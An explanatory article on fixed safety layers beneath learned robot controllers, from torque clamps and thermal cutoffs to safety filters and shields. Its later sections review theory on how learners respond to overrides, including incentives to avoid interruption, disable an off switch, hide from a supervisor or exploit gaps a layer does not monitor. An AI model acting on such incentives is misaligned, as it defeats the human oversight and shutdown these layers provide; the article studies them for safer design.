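# Hardwired safety layers beneath learned controllers, and whether learning works around them

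## What is a hardwired reflex layer, and what could learning do to it?

A reflex layer is a fixed, non-learned mechanism between a learned controller and the world that can limit, replace or stop the controller's actions. Examples include the thermal cutoff that shuts down an overheating robot, the torque limit in a motor drive, and the software filter that blocks commands likely to end in a collision. Robot makers already use "reflex" in roughly this sense. ROS's *Struct Errors*, a reference page for the software of the Franka research arm, lists a joint_reflex flag for collisions. The software detects a collision when a joint exceeds a torque threshold.

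Engineers add such layers because they can test a threshold or a short filter program far more thoroughly than a neural network. But much of the reasoning behind the layers was developed for controllers that stayed the same after installation. A learning algorithm changes the controller to raise a score, and if the layer is active during learning, its interventions affect which behaviour scores well. The resulting controller could stay well inside the limits, work only with the layer in place, or exploit a gap in the layer.

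### One command, from policy to joint

The learned part of such a system is the policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that maps what the system observes to the action it proposes. In *SENTINEL* (2025), which steers the Unitree G1 humanoid by language instructions, the policy runs 50 times a second and outputs a target angle for each of the robot's 29 motorised joints. These angles are the proposed action, and every later stage is fixed.

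Some of the bounding happens right at the exit of the network. In *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026), which also uses the G1, the target for each joint is

q_target = q_default + α·a, with α = 0.25 · τ_max / k_p

where a is the network's output, τ_max the largest torque the joint may use, and k_p the stiffness of the controller that comes next.

The command may then go through a software filter, which checks it against limits or a model of the robot's motion and either passes it on or changes it. The Franka arm has something similar. According to Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*, the arm adjusts a commanded trajectory to meet a set of recommended conditions, and aborts the motion immediately if a command violates a necessary condition, such as a joint's maximum speed.

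A proportional–derivative (PD) controller then turns the target angle into a torque. It acts like a damped spring between the joint's present angle q and its target:

τ = k_p · (q_target − q) − k_d · (joint speed)

On the G1 this controller runs at 200 Hz, so it recomputes the torque four times for each action of the policy. With the scaling above, an output of 1 at a joint resting in its default position yields a quarter of the maximum torque. If a stumble pushes the joint far from that position, the computed torque can be much larger, so designers also set a hard limit. *Fiatlux* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder to change a light bulb, clips the torque at each joint's effort limit. The motor model in *ToddlerBot* (2025), an open-source humanoid, has a torque limit that is constant when the motor brakes or turns slowly, then falls linearly to zero at top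 speed.

The motor drive supplies the current that produces torque, and it has its own limits. ODrive Robotics' *Hardware Configuration* describes a drive that starts to reduce the motor current at a lower temperature limit, reaches 0 amperes at an upper limit, and shuts off if the temperature rises another 5 °C. For example, with limits of 80 and 100 °C, the motor would start to weaken at 80 °C and produce no torque at 100 °C, and the drive would shut off at 105 °C.

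The last example is the robot's own thermal cutoff. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) uses the Go2, a four-legged Unitree robot that shuts down when any of its twelve joint motors reaches about 86 °C. The cutoff applies to any controller, learned or not. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled version driven with the manufacturer's own controller shut down at 84 °C after 34 minutes.

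The executed action is what the joint carries out after all these stages. Each time a reflex layer changes or blocks a proposed action, that is an override, and an override that stops the system is a trip. The layers are fixed in that learning does not alter them, though people still choose many of the thresholds.

### Kinds of reflex layer

The layers differ in the information they need and in how drastically they treat the proposed action.

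| Layer | What it relies on | What it does to the proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp or torque limit | A fixed bound | Cuts it down to the bound |
| Thermal current limit | A temperature reading | Weakens it more as the temperature rises |
| Safety filter | A model of how the system moves | Changes it when it would lead to an unavoidable violation |
| Shield (a safety filter, usually for discrete actions) | A finite model and a formal safety rule | Removes it from the options, or swaps it for a safe one |
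| Backup controller | A monitor and a simple trusted controller | Discards it and takes over |
| Thermal cutoff or emergency stop | A threshold or a button | Discards it and stops the machine |

Safety filters and shields rely on a safe set, which is the set of states from which some sequence of actions can keep the system within its limits from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent a crash, so it is already outside the safe set. A thermal cutoff only compares a temperature reading with a threshold, without forecasting what will happen next.

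Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish latched from unlatched switching. A latched backup controller keeps control until the system meets a release condition, while an unlatched one gives control back as soon as the system returns to the safe set. The choice affects how much of a learner's experience a single override takes up.

### Where the idea comes from

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) is an early landmark in layered robot control. Brooks gave a mobile robot a lowest layer that only avoided contact with objects. After debugging that layer, he never altered it, and he added layers on top for more ambitious behaviour, such as wandering and exploring. However, his higher layers could suppress the outputs of the lower ones, whereas a reflex layer overrides whatever sits above it.

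The trusted backup controller comes from the Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to change control software safely while the system runs. Lui Sha, one of that group, set out the principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, describes the aim as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of the first and the features of the second. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses the Boeing 777 as its example. The aircraft's normal controller is sophisticated software written for the 777, while its secondary controller derives from the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within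 the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

The unverified controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues recount how a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The guarantee from such a mechanism does not depend on how the main controller works, provided that the real system behaves like the model the mechanism relies on. This condition matters for learning because a learning algorithm tries very many behaviours and keeps the ones that score well, and some of those may lie where the model is wrong.

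Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended the approach to learning systems. They compute a shield in advance from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can come before the learner and supply a list of safe actions, or come after it and correct unsafe choices. Either way, it operates during and after learning and forbids only actions that could endanger safety.

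### How a policy learns

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. At each time step the learner observes the state of its environment (often only part of it), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ usually lies a little below 1, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

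Discounting limits how far ahead a consequence can affect learning. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, and 50 actions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 0.7% of an immediate one. If a motor overheats after nineteen minutes, the damage comes 57,000 steps later, and its discounted value is too small to affect what the controller learns.

The learner trains in episodes, which begin with a reset and end at a time limit or a failure. Developers of legged robots run most episodes in simulation, where falls do no damage, and then transfer the finished policy to the real robot. The learner also has to explore, which means taking actions whose results are uncertain. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalties discourage unsafe actions but don't guarantee that the learner will avoid them, even after training. They therefore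 argue for blocking such actions outright.

Algorithms also differ in whose experience they can use. An on-policy algorithm updates the policy from actions that its current version has just taken. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trained the walking policies of both *SENTINEL* and Ségas and colleagues, is on-policy; in the Go2 work, each update used 24 new steps from every simulated robot. An off-policy algorithm can reuse stored experience, including actions that an older policy or a different controller chose. Overrides complicate both because the executed action differs from the one the policy proposed, and the designer must decide which to record. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a shield that overwrites actions can break the link between an action and its reward, and they advise crediting the reward to the action the shield chose.

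### Five possible responses

The layer may have no effect on what a policy learns. Ségas and colleagues trained a conventional walking policy for the Go2 robot in episodes of a few seconds. The robot's motors take tens of minutes to heat up, so no episode came near the temperature cutoff. With this policy, the real robot walked at 1 metre per second with a 5 kg load for 19 minutes before triggering the cutoff.

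A learned controller adapts to a hardwired cutoff by staying clear of the limit that triggers it. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) supplied motor temperatures to the policy of another four-legged Unitree robot, the A1, and added a reward term for keeping them down. With a 3 kg load, the robot walked for more than 27 minutes without a thermal stop, compared with about 7 minutes for the baseline. Because the reward explicitly favored lower temperatures, the result is not evidence that a cutoff alone would have taught the policy to avoid overheating.

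Dependence is a policy's loss of safety or success when the layer it trained with is removed. For example, a delivery drone might train with a filter that always turns it aside before it reaches a wall. Flying straight at walls brings no penalty during training, so the policy may never learn to steer around them, and the drone would then crash without the filter.

Training could also steer a policy into conditions where the layer does not act. ODrive Robotics describes drives that always limit the current when their own electronics run hot, but limit it for a hot motor only if the user connects a temperature sensor and enables the function. Without that protection, a gait that overheated a motor while the electronics stayed cool would not trigger a thermal limit. If that gait were also faster, and the reward increased with speed, training would favour it.

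Triggering the safety layer can even raise a policy's return. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it finishes its task, and an emergency stop ends the episode. Without discounting, a policy that cannot finish loses 1,000 points in a 1,000-step episode, but only 10 if it triggers the stop at step 10. Saying that the policy triggers the layer "on purpose" here means only that training reinforced the behaviour because it raised the return.

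A learned controller can reduce the number of logged overrides either by staying clear of a limit or by moving into conditions that the reflex layer doesn't monitor. For example, overrides for overheating can become rarer because a robot has learned a gait that keeps its motors cool, or because its new gait overheats and damages a motor that isn't monitored. A falling count is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone also measures the quantity at risk, in this case motor temperature, by other means.

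Engineers also have practical reasons for usually wanting the policy to stay well away from the limits that trigger the reflex layer. According to the *Protective functions* chapter of a motor manual, builders should design the drive system so that regular operation never requires these functions, and after an over-temperature cutoff an operator has to confirm the error before the motor returns to service. On a legged robot, a sudden loss of torque can mean a fall. But a policy can also stay too far from the limits. Ségas and colleagues note that Qian's group saw their policy adopt conservative postures even when the motors were cool, which hindered it on slopes and stairs.

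### Present in training, or only at deployment

Which responses are possible depends on when the layer was active. A layer that operates during training changes the experience the policy learns from, and any of the five responses can follow. A layer added only at deployment, after learning has ended, cannot have shaped the policy. The policy may still stay within the limits, slip through a gap or cause a trip, but only by coincidence or because of something else in its training. A more likely problem is that overrides push the robot into situations its training never included.

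A layer can still affect what a policy learns after deployment. Some policies keep learning once deployed, and engineers who see a robot trip often change the reward and retrain the policy, so the layer can influence the next version through their changes.

Many robots have some safety layers that were present in training and others that were not. *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier training methods for humanoids modelled the motors mainly through joint-position limits and simple effort bounds. Flips and breakdancing make the motors brake hard, which can trigger overcurrent protection on a real robot, so the team added a training penalty for such braking. A policy trained with the older methods could have adapted closely to the simulated torque limit but not at all to the overcurrent trip or the thermal cutoff. If a safety filter was present in training and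 a thermal cutoff was not, one study may find that policies depend on the filter and another that they ignore the cutoff, without the two findings contradicting each other.

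## How does each kind of layer decide to override a command?

A reflex layer needs one rule for rejecting a proposed action and another for choosing what to execute instead. The simplest layers compare a single number with a fixed bound. More complex ones predict where the action would lead so they can intervene in time, and some can correct an action only slightly.

One example can illustrate every kind of layer. A cart is 1.2 m from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s. Its motor can speed it up or brake it at up to 2 m/s², and its policy chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 s. The policy has just proposed +2 m/s².

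### Clamps and trips

A clamp cuts a command down to a fixed range. Hobbs and colleagues give the hard version for a range from −1 to 1:

σ(u) = max(−1, min(1, u))

where u is the proposed value. A command of 0.4 passes unchanged, and a command of 3 becomes 1. They also list smooth clamps such as tanh(u), which have no sharp corner at the bound but slightly alter commands inside the range as well (0.4 becomes 0.38). A thermal current limit is a clamp whose bound shrinks as the temperature rises.

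A fixed clamp applies the same limit wherever the robot is. The cart's motor can deliver +2 m/s², so a clamp set at the motor's limit would pass that command whether the wall was one metre away or a hundred.

A threshold trip depends on a measured quantity rather than on the command. It stops the machine when the reading reaches an upper threshold and permits a restart only after the reading has fallen to a lower threshold. The gap between the two thresholds is the reset band. Suppose a robot trips at 86 °C and resets at 70 °C. Without the band, it would restart at 85.9 °C and trip again almost at once. With the band, the layer has to store whether it has tripped, because at 80 °C a robot that is warming up keeps running, while one cooling down after a trip stays off.

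A trip works well against motor overheating because cutting the current removes the main source of heat. It would do little to protect the cart, which would keep rolling towards the wall with its motor off.

### Why checking the next step is too late

Suppose the cart had a layer that rejected a command only if it would make the cart hit the wall within the next 0.1 s. The proposed +2 m/s² would leave the cart 0.99 m from the wall after that time, so the command would pass. If the policy kept sending the same command, the first rejection would come after 0.4 s, with the cart 0.24 m from the wall and moving at 2.8 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 1.96 m, so even with full braking the cart would hit the wall at about 2.6 m/s.

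The layer needs to check instead whether the command would leave the cart in its safe set. A cart with speed v and maximum braking b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so its safe set consists of the states where the remaining distance d satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2b)

At 2 m/s the cart needs 1 m to stop and has 1.2 m, so it is inside the safe set. After accelerating at 2 m/s² for 0.1 s, it would be moving at 2.2 m/s and would need 1.21 m to stop, but it would have only 0.99 m left. The command would therefore take it out of the safe set while it was still almost a metre from contact.

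In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a filter leaves out the braking limit. Their simulated system resembles the cart, but it has a limit on either side and a reward that increases towards positions beyond those limits. A policy trained through a filter that used the exact braking limit stayed safe in every episode that began in the safe set. A second filter, which assumed that velocity could change instantly, kept 99.95% of such episodes safe with a cautious setting, though at a noticeably lower return, and kept none safe with a bolder setting.

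### Switching to a backup controller

The simplest layer that uses a safe set is a switch, as in the Simplex architecture. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) states the rule compactly:

- if the proposed action leads to a next state in the safe set, execute it
- otherwise, execute the backup controller's action

The switch also looks only one step ahead, but it checks whether the next state is in the safe set, not just whether the cart has hit anything. The cart's backup action is full braking, so the switch replaces the commanded acceleration of +2 m/s² with −2 m/s².

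From any state in the safe set, the backup action leads to another state in the set. The switch accepts the policy's proposed action only if it also leads to a state in the set, and otherwise uses the backup. A cart that starts in the safe set therefore stays there whatever its policy proposes, provided the model is right.

The drawback is that an unlatched switch acts abruptly. If the policy keeps outputting +2, the switch brakes the cart at full strength for 0.6 s, lets through a single burst of acceleration, and then brakes hard again. This rapid alternation is called chattering. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators, and suggest either a reset band or a gradual blend of the two commands near the boundary.

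Designers can describe the safe set explicitly or implicitly. An explicit safe set is a formula that they work out in advance, like the stopping distance above. With an implicit safe set, the layer instead simulates the backup controller from the predicted next state. It accepts the proposal if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a backup set, a small group of states already known to be safe. A car's backup set could be standing still in a safe place. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup set could be a circle that it can fly indefinitely.

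For the cart, both methods give the same answer. For a complicated robot, an explicit set may be impossible to compute or much smaller than the true one. An implicit set needs only one simulated recovery at a time and adapts easily when the surroundings change, but small errors in the model grow as the simulation runs. Designers can shorten the recovery that the layer has to simulate, but they must compute a larger backup set in advance.

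With an implicit set, the backup controller doesn't have to be reliable, because the layer checks each recovery path that controller proposes. If the backup controller fails to find a new safe path, the system follows the last one that passed the check.

The F-16's automatic recovery system relies on an implicit set. It predicts the path of its own roll and pull-up, and acts when that path would meet the terrain plus a buffer. To decide how long the system could wait, its designers used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and began a recovery when they reached their limit of comfort. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance to the pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

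### Changing the command as little as possible

Full braking is more than the cart needs at this moment. A minimal-change filter looks for the safe action closest to the proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to u keeping the system in the safe set

For the cart, the highest acceleration that satisfies the condition over the next 0.1 s is exactly 0, so the filter lets it coast.

| Acceleration for 0.1 s | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
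|---|---|---|---|
| +2 m/s² (proposed) | 0.99 m | 2.2 m/s | 1.21 m |
| −2 m/s² (backup switch) | 1.01 m | 1.8 m/s | 0.81 m |
| 0 m/s² (minimal-change filter) | 1.00 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m |

Coasting uses up the whole margin. From the next step on, only full braking can prevent a collision, and any error in the measured distance or braking strength would cause one. Practical filters therefore usually intervene earlier.

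Most of them do so with a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For the cart, h = 2b·d − v². The filter requires that

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, h may not fall at all. Further inside it may fall, but only at a limited rate. With the common choice α(h) = λh, the condition for the cart becomes

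u ≤ −b + λ·h/(2v)

Here h is 0.8, so the bound is −2 + 0.2λ. With λ = 10 per second, the cart may coast, as in the exact calculation. With λ = 5, it must brake at 1 m/s², which leaves more margin but interferes more. With λ = 20, the filter would pass the full +2 m/s². That would be safe if the filter recomputed continuously, but this cart holds each command for 0.1 s and would leave the safe set before the next check. The guarantee therefore depends on how often the filter runs as well as on the formula.

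In many mechanical systems, the action u enters the equations of motion linearly. The barrier condition is then linear in u, and finding the nearest safe action is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve fast enough to repeat at every control step. Of the designs Hobbs and colleagues compared, only the minimal-change filter with an explicit safe set needed no backup controller, though they still recommend one for cases where the quadratic program has no solution.

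Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, applied such a filter to the joints of two real robots. It first works out the torque that the policy's target angles would produce, then searches for nearby joint accelerations that respect limits on torque, speed, position and the distance between body parts. For a joint with speed v at a distance d from its end stop, one form of the position limit is

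acceleration ≤ −λv + (λ²/4)·d

The filter permits less acceleration as the joint speeds up or nears its stop. On a Unitree H1 humanoid, a policy already trained with safety constraints broke limits 10.04 times per second without the filter and 0.80 times with it. On a Kinova Gen3 arm, the filter eliminated violations. It also kept the H1 running longer under aggressive speed commands by preventing violations that would have made another reflex layer shut the robot down.

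The remaining violations come at least partly from model error. In simulation, where the model matches the robot closely, the filter left no violations. On the real H1, the filter has to estimate outside forces from joint and motion sensors, and its estimate lags when a foot hits the ground. It therefore guarantees only that the robot stays within some distance of the safe set, and that distance grows with the error.

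The guarantee lapses if the program has no solution, which can happen even in a safe state. The position formula doesn't include the braking limit, so with λ = 4 it would require the cart to brake at 3.2 m/s² when its brakes can manage only 2 m/s², even though the cart still has room to stop. A filter's position and torque limits can therefore each be correct even when no action satisfies both.

Adding a filter to an existing policy may not prevent every violation. On a simulated Digit humanoid, *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) reports that a filter alone cut a violation score from 1.0 to 0.23. The score reached zero only when the policy had also been trained with a reward for respecting the barrier.

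### Checking that a safe plan remains

A predictive filter needs no formula for the whole safe set. At each step it searches for a plan, a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed one and ends somewhere known to be safe. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, give the standard form. Over all plans u₀, u₁, …, u_{H−1}, the filter minimises

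‖u₀ − u_proposed‖²

subject to two conditions. Every predicted state must respect the limits under any disturbance within a known bound, and the last state must lie in a terminal set where a simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The filter executes only u₀ and then plans again.

Once the layer finds a plan, it can find one at every later step, because the old plan is still valid at the next step if its first action is removed and one action from the simple controller is added at the end.

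A shorter horizon H makes the filter more cautious. Suppose the terminal set contains only states where the cart is standing still in front of the wall. Stopping from 2 m/s takes 1 s, or ten steps. With a horizon of eleven steps, the cart can coast for one and brake for ten, so the filter applies 0, as the minimal-change filter does. With ten steps, only immediate full braking fits, so the filter applies −2. With nine, it finds no plan, even though the cart is safe.

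The standard objective includes only the correction to the next action, so the filter may let a system run up to a limit and then correct it sharply, over and over. Pizarro Bejarano and his co-authors added later corrections to the objective. On a small Crazyflie drone, a filter using this objective with a ten-step horizon reduced the swings near the limit from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm.

Legged robots are difficult for predictive filters because their motion changes abruptly whenever a foot lands. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, made the problem smaller by correcting footsteps rather than joint commands. Their policy for the four-legged Unitree Go2 takes desired foot positions as input and turns them into joint targets. The filter works in four stages:

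1. It simulates the planned footsteps, with the policy in the loop, about 150 physics steps into the future.
2. If it predicts no collision, it passes the footsteps on unchanged.
3. Otherwise it tries 512 random variations of the plan in each of three rounds. It scores them on task reward, collisions and a learned estimate of what follows, and moves the plan towards the best ones.
4. It sends the first corrected foothold to the policy and starts again.

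The filter runs about three times a second while the policy runs 50 times a second, so the robot keeps its balance during the search. In simulated clutter, the filter reduced contact with obstacles to about 30 time steps per episode, fewer than with two filters that modelled the robot as a simple steerable vehicle.

More computation did not always help. Doubling the search rounds in one version from three to six cut predicted violations from 9.1 to 6.5 but raised actual contacts from 29 to 46. Each search took 639 milliseconds instead of 259, and the robot had already moved by the time a plan was ready.

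*Shield-Loco* also differs from the other filters by changing the policy's input rather than its output. Most of the remaining contacts came from swinging legs and from extra steps the policy took on its way to a safe foothold. The filter needs the shape and position of every obstacle, and it has no formal guarantee.

### Shields from a finite model

A shield applies the idea of a safe set to a system with a limited number of states and actions. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a hot-water tank must neither run dry nor reach its capacity of 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank before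 the valve was allowed to close.

The algorithm works out the 93 automatically. As Koenighofer and colleagues explain, it treats control as a game against the environment and works backwards. It first marks the states that break the safety rule, then repeatedly marks any state where, whatever the controller does, the environment could respond by moving the system into a marked state. When there are no more states to mark, the unmarked ones form the safe set. In their example, a delivery drone hovering in a free grid cell can still be in danger, because the wind could turn either of its available moves into a crash. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

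The shield can act before the policy chooses, by masking unsafe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice. Masking leaves the final decision to the policy, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of PPO and several other algorithms do. Replacement works with any policy, even one that has finished training, but it can map many proposals to the same executed action, a problem known as action aliasing. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy could submit a ranked list of actions, so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

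Worst-case shields may forbid nearly everything when rare failures are always possible. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe shields that work with probabilities instead. The risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_min(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each one, and p_min is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from there. The shield permits actions whose risk is at most a chosen threshold, for example 5% within 15 steps. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones. For replacement, the designer chooses the substitute, which could be a fixed braking action, the safest action available, or the safe action with the highest expected return.

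Applying the threshold to each decision separately weakens the guarantee. Koenighofer and colleagues describe a case in which a policy can take a risky action once and still keep the overall chance of failure below 10%. At every step, the shield allows the action because it assumes the policy will behave safely afterwards. The policy can therefore repeat the action at the next step, and the total risk can exceed 10% without any override.

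For a moving robot, the designer also has to divide continuous quantities into a finite number of cells. If one cell covered distances from 1.0 to 1.25 m, a worst-case shield for the cart would have to treat them all as 1.0 m. It would then block coasting too, even at 1.2 m, where coasting is safe.

### Computation, caution and models compared

| Layer | What the designer must supply | Work per command | Main cause of needless overrides |
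|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | A bound | One comparison | A bound set for the worst case |
| Threshold trip | Two thresholds | One comparison | A wide safety margin or reset band |
| Backup switch, explicit set | A motion model, a safe-set formula and a backup controller | One prediction and one check | A formula that covers only part of the true safe set |
| Backup switch, implicit set | A motion model, a backup controller and a backup set | One simulated recovery | A backup that is not the best possible recovery |
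| Minimal-change filter, explicit set | A motion model and a barrier function | A small optimisation | A barrier condition that acts early |
| Predictive filter | A motion model, an error bound and a terminal set | A search over whole plans | A short horizon or a wide error bound |
| Shield | A finite model and a safety rule | Usually a table lookup | Coarse cells and worst-case assumptions |

The designs differ mainly in when they do the heavy computation. Explicit safe sets and shields require most of it in advance, and the checks afterwards are fast. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, shields can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Implicit sets and predictive filters do the computation while the robot is moving. This makes them more practical for complicated machines, but the computation has to finish on time.

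A simplified model can reduce the work in both cases, but it usually makes the filter more cautious. Zhang and colleagues tested a barrier filter that treated the 29-joint Unitree G1 humanoid as a point able to change its velocity instantly. Without a filter, the robot walked without entering protected areas in 80% of simulated episodes. The more cautious settings raised this to 99.95%, but reduced the return to 90% of the unfiltered value or less. A looser setting kept 98% of the return, but only 95% of episodes were safe.

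### When the filter itself is learned

Zhang and colleagues' own method avoids most of this loss by learning the filter. One neural network estimates the worst harm that could follow from an action, and a second learns to make the smallest correction that the first rates as safe. On the same walking task, the learned filter also reached 99.95% safety, and the robot kept 97% of the unfiltered return. Some of the advantage may come from the training procedure rather than the filter, because the policy trained with the learned filter in place, whereas the simpler filter corrected a policy trained without one.

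Such a filter does the job of a reflex layer but isn't hardwired in the strict sense. Its estimate of what is safe is learned from experience, so it can be wrong in situations that were rare or absent in training, and its developers state that it has no formal guarantee. Freezing the network after training stops it from changing but doesn't make its estimates a tested rule. *Shield-Loco* is a mixed case because its physics model and obstacle shapes are fixed, while its estimate of what happens beyond the planning horizon is learned.

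A safety layer can also combine a learned model with a fixed check, as in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026). The model ranks candidate actions by predicted progress and risk, but a fixed check of the robot's geometry, speed and braking limits decides which candidates are admissible. A mistake by the model can change which admissible action the robot takes, but it can't make the check accept an inadmissible one. If no candidate passes, the robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance. If that fails, it backs up to its last acceptable position, searches again with more candidates, and finally calls for a human operator.

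## What does theory predict a learner will do when its actions are overridden?

A safety filter's guarantee holds whatever the policy proposes, so it doesn't determine what a learning algorithm will come to propose under repeated correction. Two theoretical results on this question seem to conflict. Langlois and Everitt found that some algorithms learn to ignore overrides, while others learn to avoid them, if necessary by disabling the filter. Oh and colleagues proved that a learner that trains and operates under a good enough filter loses nothing by it in the long run, which would leave the learner no incentive to get around the filter.

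### Learning as if no interruption will follow

Work on this question goes back to *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and the robot earns nothing. These interruptions lower the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the designers chose a correct reward.

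Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learner that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. They call a learner safely interruptible if its own policy, despite repeated interruptions, approaches the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. This deliberately differs from earning the most reward under interruption. For example, a safely interruptible warehouse robot would keep going out in the rain even if interruptions there reduced its reward.

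Their method treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy, not as an event in the environment. In state s, the probability of executing action a becomes

θ·I(s)·π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s)

Here π is the learned policy and π_INT is the rule for choosing actions during an interruption, such as a backup controller. I(s) indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect.

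Whether interruptions distort learning depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from executing action a in state s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, each moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action executed next

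Q-learning values the next state by its best action, even if an interruption prevents that action. Sarsa uses the action actually taken, so frequent interruptions in a state lower the learned value of going there.

A two-state example with γ = 0.5 shows the effect. In one state, the learner can earn 0.9 per step by staying put or earn 1 by moving to the other state. There it can earn 1 again, but interruptions force it to take an action worth 0. Without interruptions, always choosing the action worth 1 gives a return of 2, against 1.8 for staying put. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the return from trying to earn 1 each step falls below 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay put, while Q-learning still learns to move.

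Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action freshly drawn from the learned policy instead of the one executed. They also proved that an idealised agent, too powerful for any real computer to run, can be safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment, so high capability alone doesn't make a learner resist interruption.

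The proofs require the learner to keep trying every action in every state, so θ has to start below 1 and approach it slowly. A hardwired layer usually has θ = 1 from the start. If it blocks an action every time, the learner never gets data on what that action would have done, and the proofs no longer apply.

### A decision process with overrides built in

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to almost any kind of override. The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. They add one more component,

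P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the learned policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. With no layer, P_A(a | π, s) is just π(a | s). For a layer that masks forbidden actions, it is π(a | s)/Z for each permitted action and 0 for the rest, where Z is the total probability that the policy gave to permitted actions.

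P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the network before letting it act. But P_A can't depend on the past, so a thermal cutoff with a reset band fits the model only if the state includes the temperature and whether the cutoff has already tripped.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learner could raise its return by responding to overrides. The first, which they call an adversarial state incentive, is to steer towards states where the layer restricts it less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. The second, an adversarial policy incentive, is to shape its present action, or the policy itself, so that the layer does not override it.

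"Adversarial" is a strong word for some of this behaviour, since a cart that slows down well before a wall is also steering towards states where its filter restricts it less. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports good and bad versions of this behaviour on the same landing task. Two algorithms trained under fixed intervention rules both learned to avoid interventions, one by landing successfully and the other by staying away from the ground.

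Which incentives arise depends on the algorithm's objective. Evolution strategies test many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total return, regardless of why they scored well. They therefore search for the policy that performs best with the safety layer in place, so both incentives apply.

P_A doesn't appear in Q-learning's equations, so if the algorithm converges, it converges to the policy that would be best without the layer, and neither incentive applies. The same is true of what Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa, which, like the repaired version above, draws the next action in its target from the learned policy.

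Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action in its updates. Its estimates include the effect of future overrides, so it can learn to avoid states where overrides reduce its return. This state incentive is the only one that applies, because Q(s, a) is the value of a once a has been executed. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q therefore ignores the chance that the layer will replace that action. Empirical Sarsa's equations may also have no solution, in which case it isn't guaranteed to converge.

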